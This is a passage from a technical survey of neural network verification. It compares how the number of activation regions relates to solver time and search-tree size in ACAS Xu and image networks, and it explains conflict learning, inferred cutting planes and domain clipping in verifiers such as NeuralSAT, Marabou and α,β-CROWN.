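The original networks have region counts close to 7,876, the arrangement formula's value for 125 neurons in one layer. The unpenalized networks have 15% fewer regions than this and the penalized ones 9% more. Both counts are tiny compared with 2^125, or about 4 × 10^37. Although the penalized networks have more regions, the solver took one fourteenth as long on them as on the unpenalized ones.

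Solver time increases with R among the networks trained without a penalty, but decreases with R among the penalized networks. The four unpenalized versions rank in the same order by regions and by time, and a 36% drop in regions goes with a sevenfold speedup. The order is exactly reversed among the penalized networks, from the original, which has the most regions and is the fastest, to the pruned version, which has the fewest and is the slowest.

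Pruning made these networks less accurate, so the pruned versions may compute functions that are harder to minimize. This does not explain the slowdown of the students, which match the test function almost as well as the originals. The penalized students have 37% fewer regions and 20% fewer neurons than the originals but took twice as long to solve.

Region reduction made the solver three times as fast on the unpenalized networks while removing 16% of their regions. It also removed neurons and their binary variables, so the speedup cannot be attributed to the lower R alone. Tightening the original network's bounds, which took about one second of preparation, gave the same speedup, from 146.5 to 49.3 seconds, without removing any regions.

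The same study includes networks with two inputs that model a chemical reaction that turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. Plate and colleagues did not count the regions of these networks, but counts for other two-input networks grow roughly with the square of the number of neurons. Doubling the number of layers from four to eight, with 30 neurons each, should therefore multiply R by about four. The average times, again over five networks, were as follows.

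| Layers of 30 neurons | No penalty | Penalty of 10^-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.6 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| 6 | 728.6 seconds | 0.24 seconds |
| 8 | over 6,700 seconds, one of five solved | 0.39 seconds |

The time grew by a factor of about four with the penalty and more than 200 without it, and the latter is far more than R plausibly grew. Interval arithmetic bounds typically widen exponentially with depth, and a weight penalty slows this growth. The relaxation of a deep unpenalized network is therefore much looser, so the solver has to split far more often.

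### Exact counts for the ACAS Xu networks

In *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020) counted every region in the input boxes of four safety properties for all 45 ACAS Xu networks. Their version of the cutting algorithm stores each piece with all its corners, edges and higher-dimensional faces, and records which faces contain which. After a cut, the program uses this record to find the faces of the two new pieces.

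Properties 1 and 2 share a large input box, in which the intruder is far away and much slower. Property 3 has a small box with the intruder directly ahead.

| Input box | Smallest R | Median R | Largest R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties 1 and 2 | 39,810 | 341,409 | 1,295,596 |
| Property 3 | 88 | 1,305 | 70,631 |

Even the largest count is about what 20 independently switching neurons could produce. It is about 15,000 times smaller than the one-layer value of 2.0 × 10^10, so depth did not raise R above that value in these boxes.

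The listing program's running time depends almost entirely on R. On eight processors, it took between 1.7 and 2.3 milliseconds per region on every network for property 1, and 31,312 seconds for all 45 networks. The time per region differs between programs, though. NNV, which also computes all the exact pieces, solves an optimization problem to test each cut. It found the same number of regions for property 3 but took 7,457 seconds, compared with 511 seconds for Yang and colleagues' program.

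Yang and colleagues also ran ReluVal, which bounds the outputs with a refined form of interval arithmetic and splits the input box instead of fixing phases. ReluVal proved property 1 for all 45 networks in 467 seconds, 67 times as fast as listing the regions. For property 2, ReluVal took 28,019 seconds and the listing program took 255. The listing program was faster partly because it had already computed the regions for property 1 and only had to check them against the new condition. For the two properties together, listing took 31,567 seconds and ReluVal took 28,486.

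ReluVal's total for property 2 comes almost entirely from three networks. The property is false on one of them, where ReluVal took 13,524 seconds to find a counterexample and Reluplex took 89. The property holds on the other two, which give the best available test of whether R determines the solving time because both properties hold for them in the same box. The following table gives the times in seconds, with a limit of 18,000 (five hours). Each pair of numbers gives a network's row and column in a grid of five rows and nine columns.

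| Program | Network 3,3: property 1 | Network 3,3: property 2 | Network 4,2: property 1 | Network 4,2: property 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | 2.1 | 6,166 | 4.6 | 7,842 |
| Reluplex | 3,891 | over 18,000 | 8,428 | over 18,000 |
| Marabou | 2,384 | over 18,000 | 4,875 | over 18,000 |
| Marabou, with the box divided | 419 | over 18,000 | 1,309 | over 18,000 |
| Listing all regions | 614 | 5.3, reusing the regions | 927 | 6.6, reusing the regions |

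Network 3,3 has 341,409 patterns in the box for both property 1 and property 2, and network 4,2 has 484,417. The bounds at the start of the search are also the same for both properties. Yet ReluVal took nearly 3,000 times as long on property 2 as on property 1 for network 3,3. Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold, while property 2 requires that this score is never the highest of the five. Of the 45 networks, 39 violate property 2, so the ones that satisfy it may do so only narrowly. When the margin is narrow, the verifier has to split until the relaxation error is nearly gone, which would explain the extra time.

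Even including the time spent finding the regions, listing was about ten times as fast as ReluVal on property 2 for this network. Listing can also be faster than Gurobi when there are only two inputs. Yang and colleagues' program listed 16,760 regions of a two-input network with 500 neurons in 25 seconds. At that rate, listing the 6,717 regions of the unpenalized networks in the previous table would take about ten seconds, while Gurobi took 147 seconds to minimize the output. This comparison is rough because the machines and processor counts differ.

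A more extreme case is a three-input network with nine layers and 1,427 neurons, which represents several steps of a controller and the system it controls. Its input box contains 25,312 regions. Listing them took 449 seconds, while Marabou did not finish within ten hours, even with the box divided. A version with 14 layers and 2,292 neurons has the same number of regions, and Marabou failed on it as well. A small R therefore does not guarantee that a verifier that branches on phases will have a short search.

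### Where R does predict the time

Within a single ACAS Xu property, solving time tends to rise with R. In Yang and colleagues' results for the 42 networks that satisfy property 3, I calculate a rank correlation of about 0.93 between R and Reluplex's time, where 1 would mean that the two orders agree perfectly. For ReluVal on the same networks, it is about 0.65. ReluVal took 223 seconds on a network with 1,857 patterns but only 4.3 seconds on one with 39,529. Reluplex took 255 and 4,942 seconds on the same two networks, so its time rose with R. The difference makes sense because Reluplex branches on phases and ReluVal doesn't.

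For property 1, R also correlates strongly with ReluVal's time, at about 0.87 over 39 of the 45 networks. So the number of patterns can be a good predictor of even an input-splitting verifier's time when the box, the property and the network's shape are all fixed.

These correlations do not prove that extra patterns cause the extra time. A network with more unstable neurons in a box tends to have both more patterns and a looser relaxation, and Yang and colleagues do not report the number of unstable neurons. The two-input experiments vary these quantities more independently, and the tightness of the relaxation had a large effect in them even with R held constant. No comparable experiment changes only R while holding the relaxation and the property constant. In the available data, R is useful for ranking similar networks on the same question, but the relaxation and the property's slack determine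 how many patterns a solver can handle at once.

### Splits compared with patterns

Split counts can be compared more directly than times because they do not depend on the computer. The original Reluplex experiments in 2017 used the same properties. A tree with one leaf for each of the R realized patterns would need R - 1 splits, which adds up to 295,472 over the 42 networks that satisfy property 3. Reluplex needed 52,080 splits, 18% of that total, so an average leaf of its search covered between five and six patterns.

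For property 1, Reluplex solved 41 of the 45 networks with 1,522,384 splits. Depending on which four ran out of time, one leaf per pattern in the other 41 would have required between 12.8 and 16.8 million splits, so Reluplex used between 9% and 12% of that number. In both cases, the relaxation reduced the number of splits by a factor of about five to eleven compared with separating every pattern. The reduction compared with 2^300 is far larger, and nearly all of it comes from how few patterns occur.

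Split counts are low partly because Reluplex avoids branching for as long as possible. It lets a neuron's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU constraint and tries to repair the violation. It splits on a neuron's phase only after repairing that neuron five times. For property 3, the deepest path had 22 nested splits on average, although each network has 300 neurons.

The number of splits, like the solver time, depends on the property being checked. In the same box, Reluplex used about 37,000 splits per network to prove property 1, but 88,388 on the one network for which it proved property 2. When it found a counterexample to property 2, it used about 8,100 splits on average.

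A solver that makes few splits can still be slow. Reluplex took about half a second per split on property 3, whereas the listing program took less than 2 milliseconds per region. Listing all the regions was therefore about 55 times as fast overall, even though it separated every pattern. The listing program ran on eight processors and Reluplex on only one, which explains some of the difference.

Solving time can rise abruptly once a solver has to branch. In the 2017 experiments, Gurobi was tested on eight simple properties of two ACAS Xu networks. It solved three in about one second each, without splitting. The other five required splits, and Gurobi solved none within four hours.

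### Tree sizes for image networks

Published tree sizes for image networks are also small. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, recorded the trees that α,β-CROWN built for problems on five networks. The sizes in the table are apparently averages per problem. The last column gives the smallest number of unstable neurons for which a complete tree would be at least as large.

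| Network | Nodes | Unstable neurons needed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers | 163 | 7 |
| MNIST, four layers | 2,535 | 11 |
| OVAL21, base | 896 | 9 |
| OVAL21, deep | 366 | 8 |
| OVAL21, wide | 877 | 9 |

The two MNIST networks appear to be the ones with 512 and 1,024 neurons that *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes under the same names. A complete tree over just 11 neurons would then be larger than the average tree for the 1,024-neuron network. If a typical problem has more than 11 unstable neurons, which is likely but not reported, the search stays well below 2^n. Neither study counts the realized patterns, so we can't tell whether the search also stays below R.

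The published sizes also come from a selected sample of problems. Fukuda and colleagues chose problems of moderate difficulty, judging by the size of the tree that a basic verifier built, so the sample leaves out problems that close at the root and problems that would need enormous trees.

Ren and colleagues also recorded how the lower bound changes along each path of the tree. In four of the five networks, the bound never fell from one node to the next on more than 97% of the paths. In the four-layer MNIST network, the share was 72%. The bound can fall because α,β-CROWN optimizes the relaxation anew at each node and sometimes finds a looser one. Usually, each split raises the bound a little and the path ends when the bound becomes positive, so the path's depth depends on how fast the relaxation improves.

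Their method uses this regularity to skip nodes. It fixes several phases at once instead of computing a bound after every split, then searches back and forth along the path for the depth at which the bound turns positive. On 500 problems, this reduced the average time by 17% to 30% compared with existing verifiers. R was the same for all of the verifiers because they ran on the same networks and boxes.

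The order in which a verifier visits sub-problems can matter even more. Fukuda and colleagues compared a breadth-first search with a guided search that favours sub-problems likely to contain a counterexample, which are those deep in the tree that still have a very negative bound. Both searches used the same bounding method and the same rule for choosing neurons. On 115 problems for the smallest of three networks trained on CIFAR-10, the breadth-first search solved 27 within 1,000 seconds and the guided search solved 106. On the two-layer MNIST network, the breadth-first search solved 95 problems and the guided search solved 92. The guided search gains mainly on false properties, because a single counterexample disproves a property however many patterns the region contains.

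## How do verifiers avoid searching patterns that no input realizes?

When a plain branch-and-bound search proves the property on one sub-problem, it doesn't reuse the proof, even if the same argument would close many others. Conflict learning and inferred cutting planes apply such results to the rest of the search. Domain clipping instead gets more information out of each split. Unlike region reduction, all three work on the unmodified network, and they find more than the links between pairs of neurons that dependency analysis looks for.

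A verifier can skip a sub-problem either because no input produces its ReLU phases or because an earlier proof already covers every input that does. Only the first reason requires R to be smaller than 2^n. The published results combine the effects of both.

### Conflict learning

A conflict is a set of phases for which the verifier has shown that no input in the region both produces them and violates the property. The verifier stores it as a clause, a rule that at least one of these phases must be different. It then closes any node that contains all the phases of a conflict. If a node contains all but one of them, the remaining neuron must have the opposite phase, so the verifier can set that phase without branching.

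The idea comes from solvers for logic formulas. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, built a verifier called NeuralSAT around it. Their example has inputs x1 between -1 and 1 and x2 between -2 and 2, and two neurons:

- zA = -0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1
- zB = x1 + x2 - 1

The output is ReLU(zB) - ReLU(zA) - 1, and NeuralSAT has to prove that it is never positive.

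1. With no phase fixed, the upper bound on the output is 1, which is too high. NeuralSAT tries zB off.
2. The bound falls to -1, which closes this node. NeuralSAT stores the clause "zB must be on" and returns to the root.
3. The clause fixes zB as on without a split. The inequality zB ≥ 0 raises the lower bound of zA to 0.5, so zA must be on too.
4. With both neurons on, no input gives a positive output. NeuralSAT stores "zB must be off", which contradicts the first clause, and the search ends.

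The only pattern that no input produces is zA off with zB on. NeuralSAT skipped it in step 3 because of the recomputed bounds, not a learned clause. Both learned clauses came from realized patterns for which the property holds.

A clause that lists every phase on the path to a closed node is useless for the rest of the same tree. Any other branch assigns the opposite phase to the neuron where it split from that path, so it can never contain all the phases in the clause. The clause becomes useful if the verifier shortens it or starts a new tree.

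Shortening a clause can cut the badly ordered search from the section on tree size from 15 nodes to five. In that search, the verifier had to prove that f = ReLU(z2) - ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z3) is at least -0.1 in the small network, and it split z3, then z2, then z1. Suppose the first leaf it closes has all three neurons on. Fixing z1 as on is enough by itself for a bound of 1, so the verifier can drop the phases of z2 and z3 and shorten the clause to "z1 must be off". It then returns to the root, fixes z1 as off and gets a bound of 0, which completes the proof.

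This clause covers four patterns, two realized and two impossible. Only two of the 15 nodes in the full tree were infeasible, so most of the saving comes from covering several realized patterns with one proof.

*PICID* describes a systematic way to shorten conflicts. Whenever Marabou closes a sub-problem, the method analyses the proof and keeps only the phases the proof depends on. For the leaf with z3 on, z2 off and z1 on, the phases of z1 and z2 alone cause the contradiction, so the method stores the conflict "z1 on, z2 off", which also applies when z3 is off.

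NeuralSAT also restarts occasionally, abandoning the current tree but keeping its clauses so that a new tree with a different order of splits can use them. Duong and colleagues report that clause learning and restarts together solved 53% more problems on a hard benchmark. That figure includes the effects of both clauses about impossible phases and clauses about phases for which the property holds.

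### Reusing conflicts for related questions

Many applications require a series of similar verification queries on one network. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse the conflicts from each query in later ones. A conflict remains valid if the network is the same, the new input region lies inside the old one, and the new set of forbidden outputs lies inside the old set. This is because an input that had the conflict's phases and violated the new property would also have violated the old one, which the verifier has already ruled out.

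The rule does not work in the other direction. In the small network, z1 can never be on when x1 is at most 0.4, but it can be on in the full box.

Conflicts about impossible phases could be reused more widely than this rule allows. In the small network, "z1 on, z2 off" is impossible on the box, so it is a conflict for every property on that box, but the conflict "z1 on" depended on the requirement that f be at least -0.1. Properties 1 and 2 of the ACAS Xu networks share a box but forbid different outputs, so a verifier that recorded which conflicts were about impossible phases could carry those from one property to the other. Elsaleh and colleagues store conflicts without recording the reason for each.

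Their method adds a few steps to Marabou's search:

1. Before a new question, load the valid conflicts from earlier questions into CaDiCaL, a solver for logic formulas.
2. At each node, compute bounds as usual, then pass all the fixed phases to CaDiCaL.
3. If the phases contradict the stored clauses, close the node. If the clauses imply further phases, fix those as well.
4. When the bounds close a node, store its phases as a new conflict unless a shorter stored conflict already covers it.

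Elsaleh and colleagues tested conflict reuse on 1,000 MNIST images, searching for the largest radius around each image within which the label stays the same. The search resembles a binary search, so each query can reuse conflicts found at any larger radius already tried. Reuse lowered the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of completed searches from 160 to 185.

In a second test, the verifier checked conditions for a spacecraft-docking controller. Whenever it ran out of time on a box, it cut the box in half, and both halves inherited the conflicts found so far. The average time over 491 problems fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.

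Most stored conflicts were never used. The image searches stored 107.4 conflicts on average, but inherited conflicts closed a node or fixed a phase only 8.2 times. In the docking problems, the averages were 7.9 and 1.7. A single use can still save a lot of time if it removes a large part of the tree. Usage is probably low partly because Elsaleh and colleagues do not shorten their conflicts, and a long conflict applies to few nodes.

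### Cutting planes from closed sub-problems

A clause has no effect until the search has fixed all but one of its phases. A cutting plane, an extra linear inequality added to the relaxation, can improve the bounds earlier. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) presents BICCOS, a method that turns closed sub-problems into such inequalities and is part of α,β-CROWN.

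The inequality uses the binary variables δ of the big-M encoding, where 1 means on and 0 means off. Suppose a closed sub-problem has some neurons fixed on and others fixed off. The cut is

(sum of δ over the neurons fixed on) - (sum of δ over the neurons fixed off) ≤ (number fixed on) - 1.

The left side reaches its maximum, the number of neurons fixed on, only if every listed neuron has its listed phase. Every other combination gives a value at least 1 lower, so the cut excludes exactly the closed combination. For example, if neurons 1 and 3 are both off in the closed sub-problem, the cut is -δ1 - δ3 ≤ -1, or δ1 + δ3 ≥ 1.

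The relaxation lets each δ take any value between 0 and 1, so a cut can help before any split. In the earlier example with four corners, z1 = x1 + x2 - 1.5 and z2 = x1 - x2 - 1.5 are never on together, which gives the cut δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1. Without the cut, the maximum sum of the two outputs in the relaxation is 0.75, reached at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and δ1 = δ2 = 0.75. Each output is at most 0.5·δ, so the cut lowers the maximum to 0.5, the exact value. In a larger network, this improvement would apply to every sub-problem where neither neuron has been split.

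This cut came from an impossible combination, but most of the method does not require one. Zhou, Brix and colleagues call any sub-problem "infeasible" once its bound proves the property, whether or not it contains inputs. When a cut removes realized patterns, the new bound applies only to inputs that might still violate the property, and no longer bounds the network's true minimum over the whole region. The verifier has only those inputs left to check.

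Long cuts have the same weakness as long clauses. In the small network, the leaf with all three neurons on gives the cut δ1 + δ2 + δ3 ≤ 2, which leaves the root's bound for f at -0.125. The shortened cut, δ1 ≤ 0, raises the bound to 0 and proves the property immediately.

Trying every subset of phases would take too long, so BICCOS guesses which ones it can drop:

1. Score each split on the path by how much it raised the lower bound.
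2. Keep the phases whose multipliers in the bound calculation are positive, because the current bound depends on them.
3. Of the others, drop the half with the lowest scores and recompute the bound.
4. If the bound still proves the property, add the shorter cut to all open sub-problems.

The method can repeat these steps, but the experiments ran only one round of shortening per sub-problem, and only during the first 40 iterations of the search. BICCOS also explores sub-problems near the root first, since their conflicts are already short. An optional first stage builds several small trees with different splits, so cuts from one tree can close nodes in another.

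With only inferred cuts and shortening, the average number of sub-problems on one CIFAR-10 network fell from 63,810 to 18,614, and the share of images verified rose from 45.5% to 47.5%. On another CIFAR-10 network, the share verified rose from 51% to 55%, but the average number of sub-problems also rose, from 1,566 to 26,609. These averages cover only solved problems, so the additional problems solved were probably much harder than the rest. Zhou, Brix and colleagues do not report how many cuts excluded impossible combinations.

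### Domain clipping

Because fast verifiers usually keep the pre-activation bounds from the root, they can overlook phases that a split has made impossible. Clip-and-Verify, another component of α,β-CROWN, updates those bounds cheaply. After each split on a neuron, it does the following:

1. Write the new phase as a linear inequality on the inputs. For neurons in later layers, use the linear bounds that the verifier computed at the root.
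2. Shrink the input box as far as each inequality allows. If an input's lower limit rises above its upper limit, the node is infeasible.
3. Recompute the pre-activation bounds over the smaller box, and tighten the bounds of selected neurons further with the inequalities themselves.
4. Treat every neuron whose bounds now allow only one phase as stable, and compute a new bound on the output.

For later layers, the inequality in step 1 is necessary for the phase but may not be sufficient, so clipping the box keeps every input that produces the phase and may also keep some that don't.

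Zhou, Chavez and colleagues give an example with x1 between -1 and 2, x2 between -2 and 1, and two neurons:

- z1 = x1 - 7·x2 + 6
- z2 = 5·x1 - x2 - 7

At the root, z1 ranges from -2 to 22 and z2 from -13 to 5, so both neurons are unstable. Fixing the first neuron as off requires x1 - 7·x2 + 6 ≤ 0. Since x1 is at least -1, x2 must be at least 5/7, and since x2 is at most 1, x1 must be at most 1. Over this smaller box, z2 is at most -19/7, so the second neuron is off without a split, and the verifier avoids the infeasible node where the first neuron is off and the second is on.

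The property in the example is that ReLU(z1) - ReLU(z2) is never negative. With both neurons off, the output is 0, so the property holds on this half. It fails on the other half, where the input (2, 1) gives -1.

Step 2 alone, which Zhou, Chavez and colleagues call relaxed clipping, loses information because the result must be a box. Suppose both inputs lie between -1 and 1, with z1 = x1 + x2 - 0.1 and z2 = -x1 - x2 - 0.1. If z1 is on, x1 + x2 is at least 0.1, so z2 is at most -0.2 and must be off. But shrinking the box only raises each input's lower limit from -1 to -0.9, and z2 can still reach 1.7 over that box.

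Complete clipping, the additional tightening in step 3, uses the inequality directly. In the earlier example, z1 is at most zero, so z2 is at most z2 - 5·z1. That difference equals 34·x2 - 37, which is at most -3 because x2 is at most 1. So z2 is at most -3, which is its exact maximum when z1 is off. The method finds the best multiplier, here 5, just by sorting a short list of candidates, one per input. The result is exact for a single inequality, but when there are several, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time and gets a valid bound that may not be the tightest.

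Clip-and-Verify reports its largest reduction, 96% fewer sub-problems, when splitting the input box instead of fixing phases. As the first section noted, splitting the box never creates an infeasible node. The inequality here comes from the output bound. If the verifier has shown that the output is at least x1 + 0.2, the property holds wherever x1 is at least -0.2, and only the rest of the box needs further work. The savings therefore come entirely from discarding inputs for which the verifier has proved the property, not from ruling out impossible patterns.

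| Benchmark, splitting the input box | Sub-problems without clipping | With complete clipping | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller stability (LSNC) | 142,293,985 | 5,334,421 | 96% |
| ACAS Xu | 7,154,387 | 1,533,068 | 79% |
| Database and network components (NN4Sys) | 4,440,252 | 2,141,288 | 52% |

Results for splits on neurons are more relevant. The next table shows the average number of sub-problems per solved problem, with the share of problems solved in brackets. The baseline is β-CROWN.

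| Benchmark, splitting neurons | Baseline | BICCOS | Clipping | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small adversarially trained network | 12,621 (45.5%) | 3,623 (48.5%) | 1,037 (45.5%) | 2,074 (48.5%) |
| CIFAR-10, residual network | 2,106 (83.3%) | 5,429 (87.5%) | 478 (86.1%) | 2,643 (88.9%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,536 (59.5%) | 770 (60.5%) | 153 (63.0%) | 122 (65.5%) |
| TinyImageNet | 831 (67.5%) | 498 (69.0%) | 188 (70.0%) | 118 (72.0%) |

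The first row is the fairest comparison for clipping, because clipping and the baseline solved the same share of problems. Clipping needed 92% fewer sub-problems there. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, clipping reduced the average number of sub-problems even though it solved more problems.

These reductions could come from infeasible sub-problems, from implied phases, or from a tighter relaxation that covers more realized patterns at once. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues count infeasible sub-problems as verified, so the three contributions can't be separated from the table. One could count the infeasible sub-problems by running a linear program without the property on each closed one. In deep networks this count would be only a lower bound, because the relaxation allows some phases that no input produces.

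### What feasibility checks cost

Solving a linear program at every node would detect many more infeasible nodes than bound propagation does, but it is too slow for large networks. Zhou, Brix and colleagues tried CPLEX, a commercial solver, on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks with between 5.4 million and more than 30 million parameters. CPLEX could not solve even the first linear program within 200 seconds. NeuralSAT does use linear programs and solves them with Gurobi, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

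On one problem for a small ACAS Xu network, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues replaced their own method, complete clipping, with Gurobi. A round of tightening took 2.5 seconds with Gurobi and 0.0028 seconds with complete clipping on a graphics processor, nearly 900 times as fast. Clipping's bounds were off by 0.00085 on average. Gurobi still took 2.08 seconds when stopped after a single step, because it spends most of its time on preparation.

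Cheap checks also add up. BICCOS spends between 3 and 20 seconds in total on shortening conflicts in hard problems, and the preliminary trees take another 2 to 10 seconds, which can exceed the whole solving time of an easy problem. For clipping, the cost depends mainly on how many neurons get individually tightened bounds. On another small CIFAR-10 network, the results were as follows:

| Neurons tightened per layer | Problems solved | Average sub-problems | Average seconds |
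|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 6,109 | 4.20 |
| 20 | 86 | 4,462 | 4.24 |
| 50 | 86 | 4,373 | 4.83 |
| All | 85 | 1,882 | 8.23 |

Tightening every neuron cut the number of sub-problems by more than two thirds but nearly doubled the time, and one problem the verifier could otherwise solve timed out. On NN4Sys, complete clipping halved the number of sub-problems but raised the total time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Relaxed clipping left more sub-problems but took 1,194 seconds.
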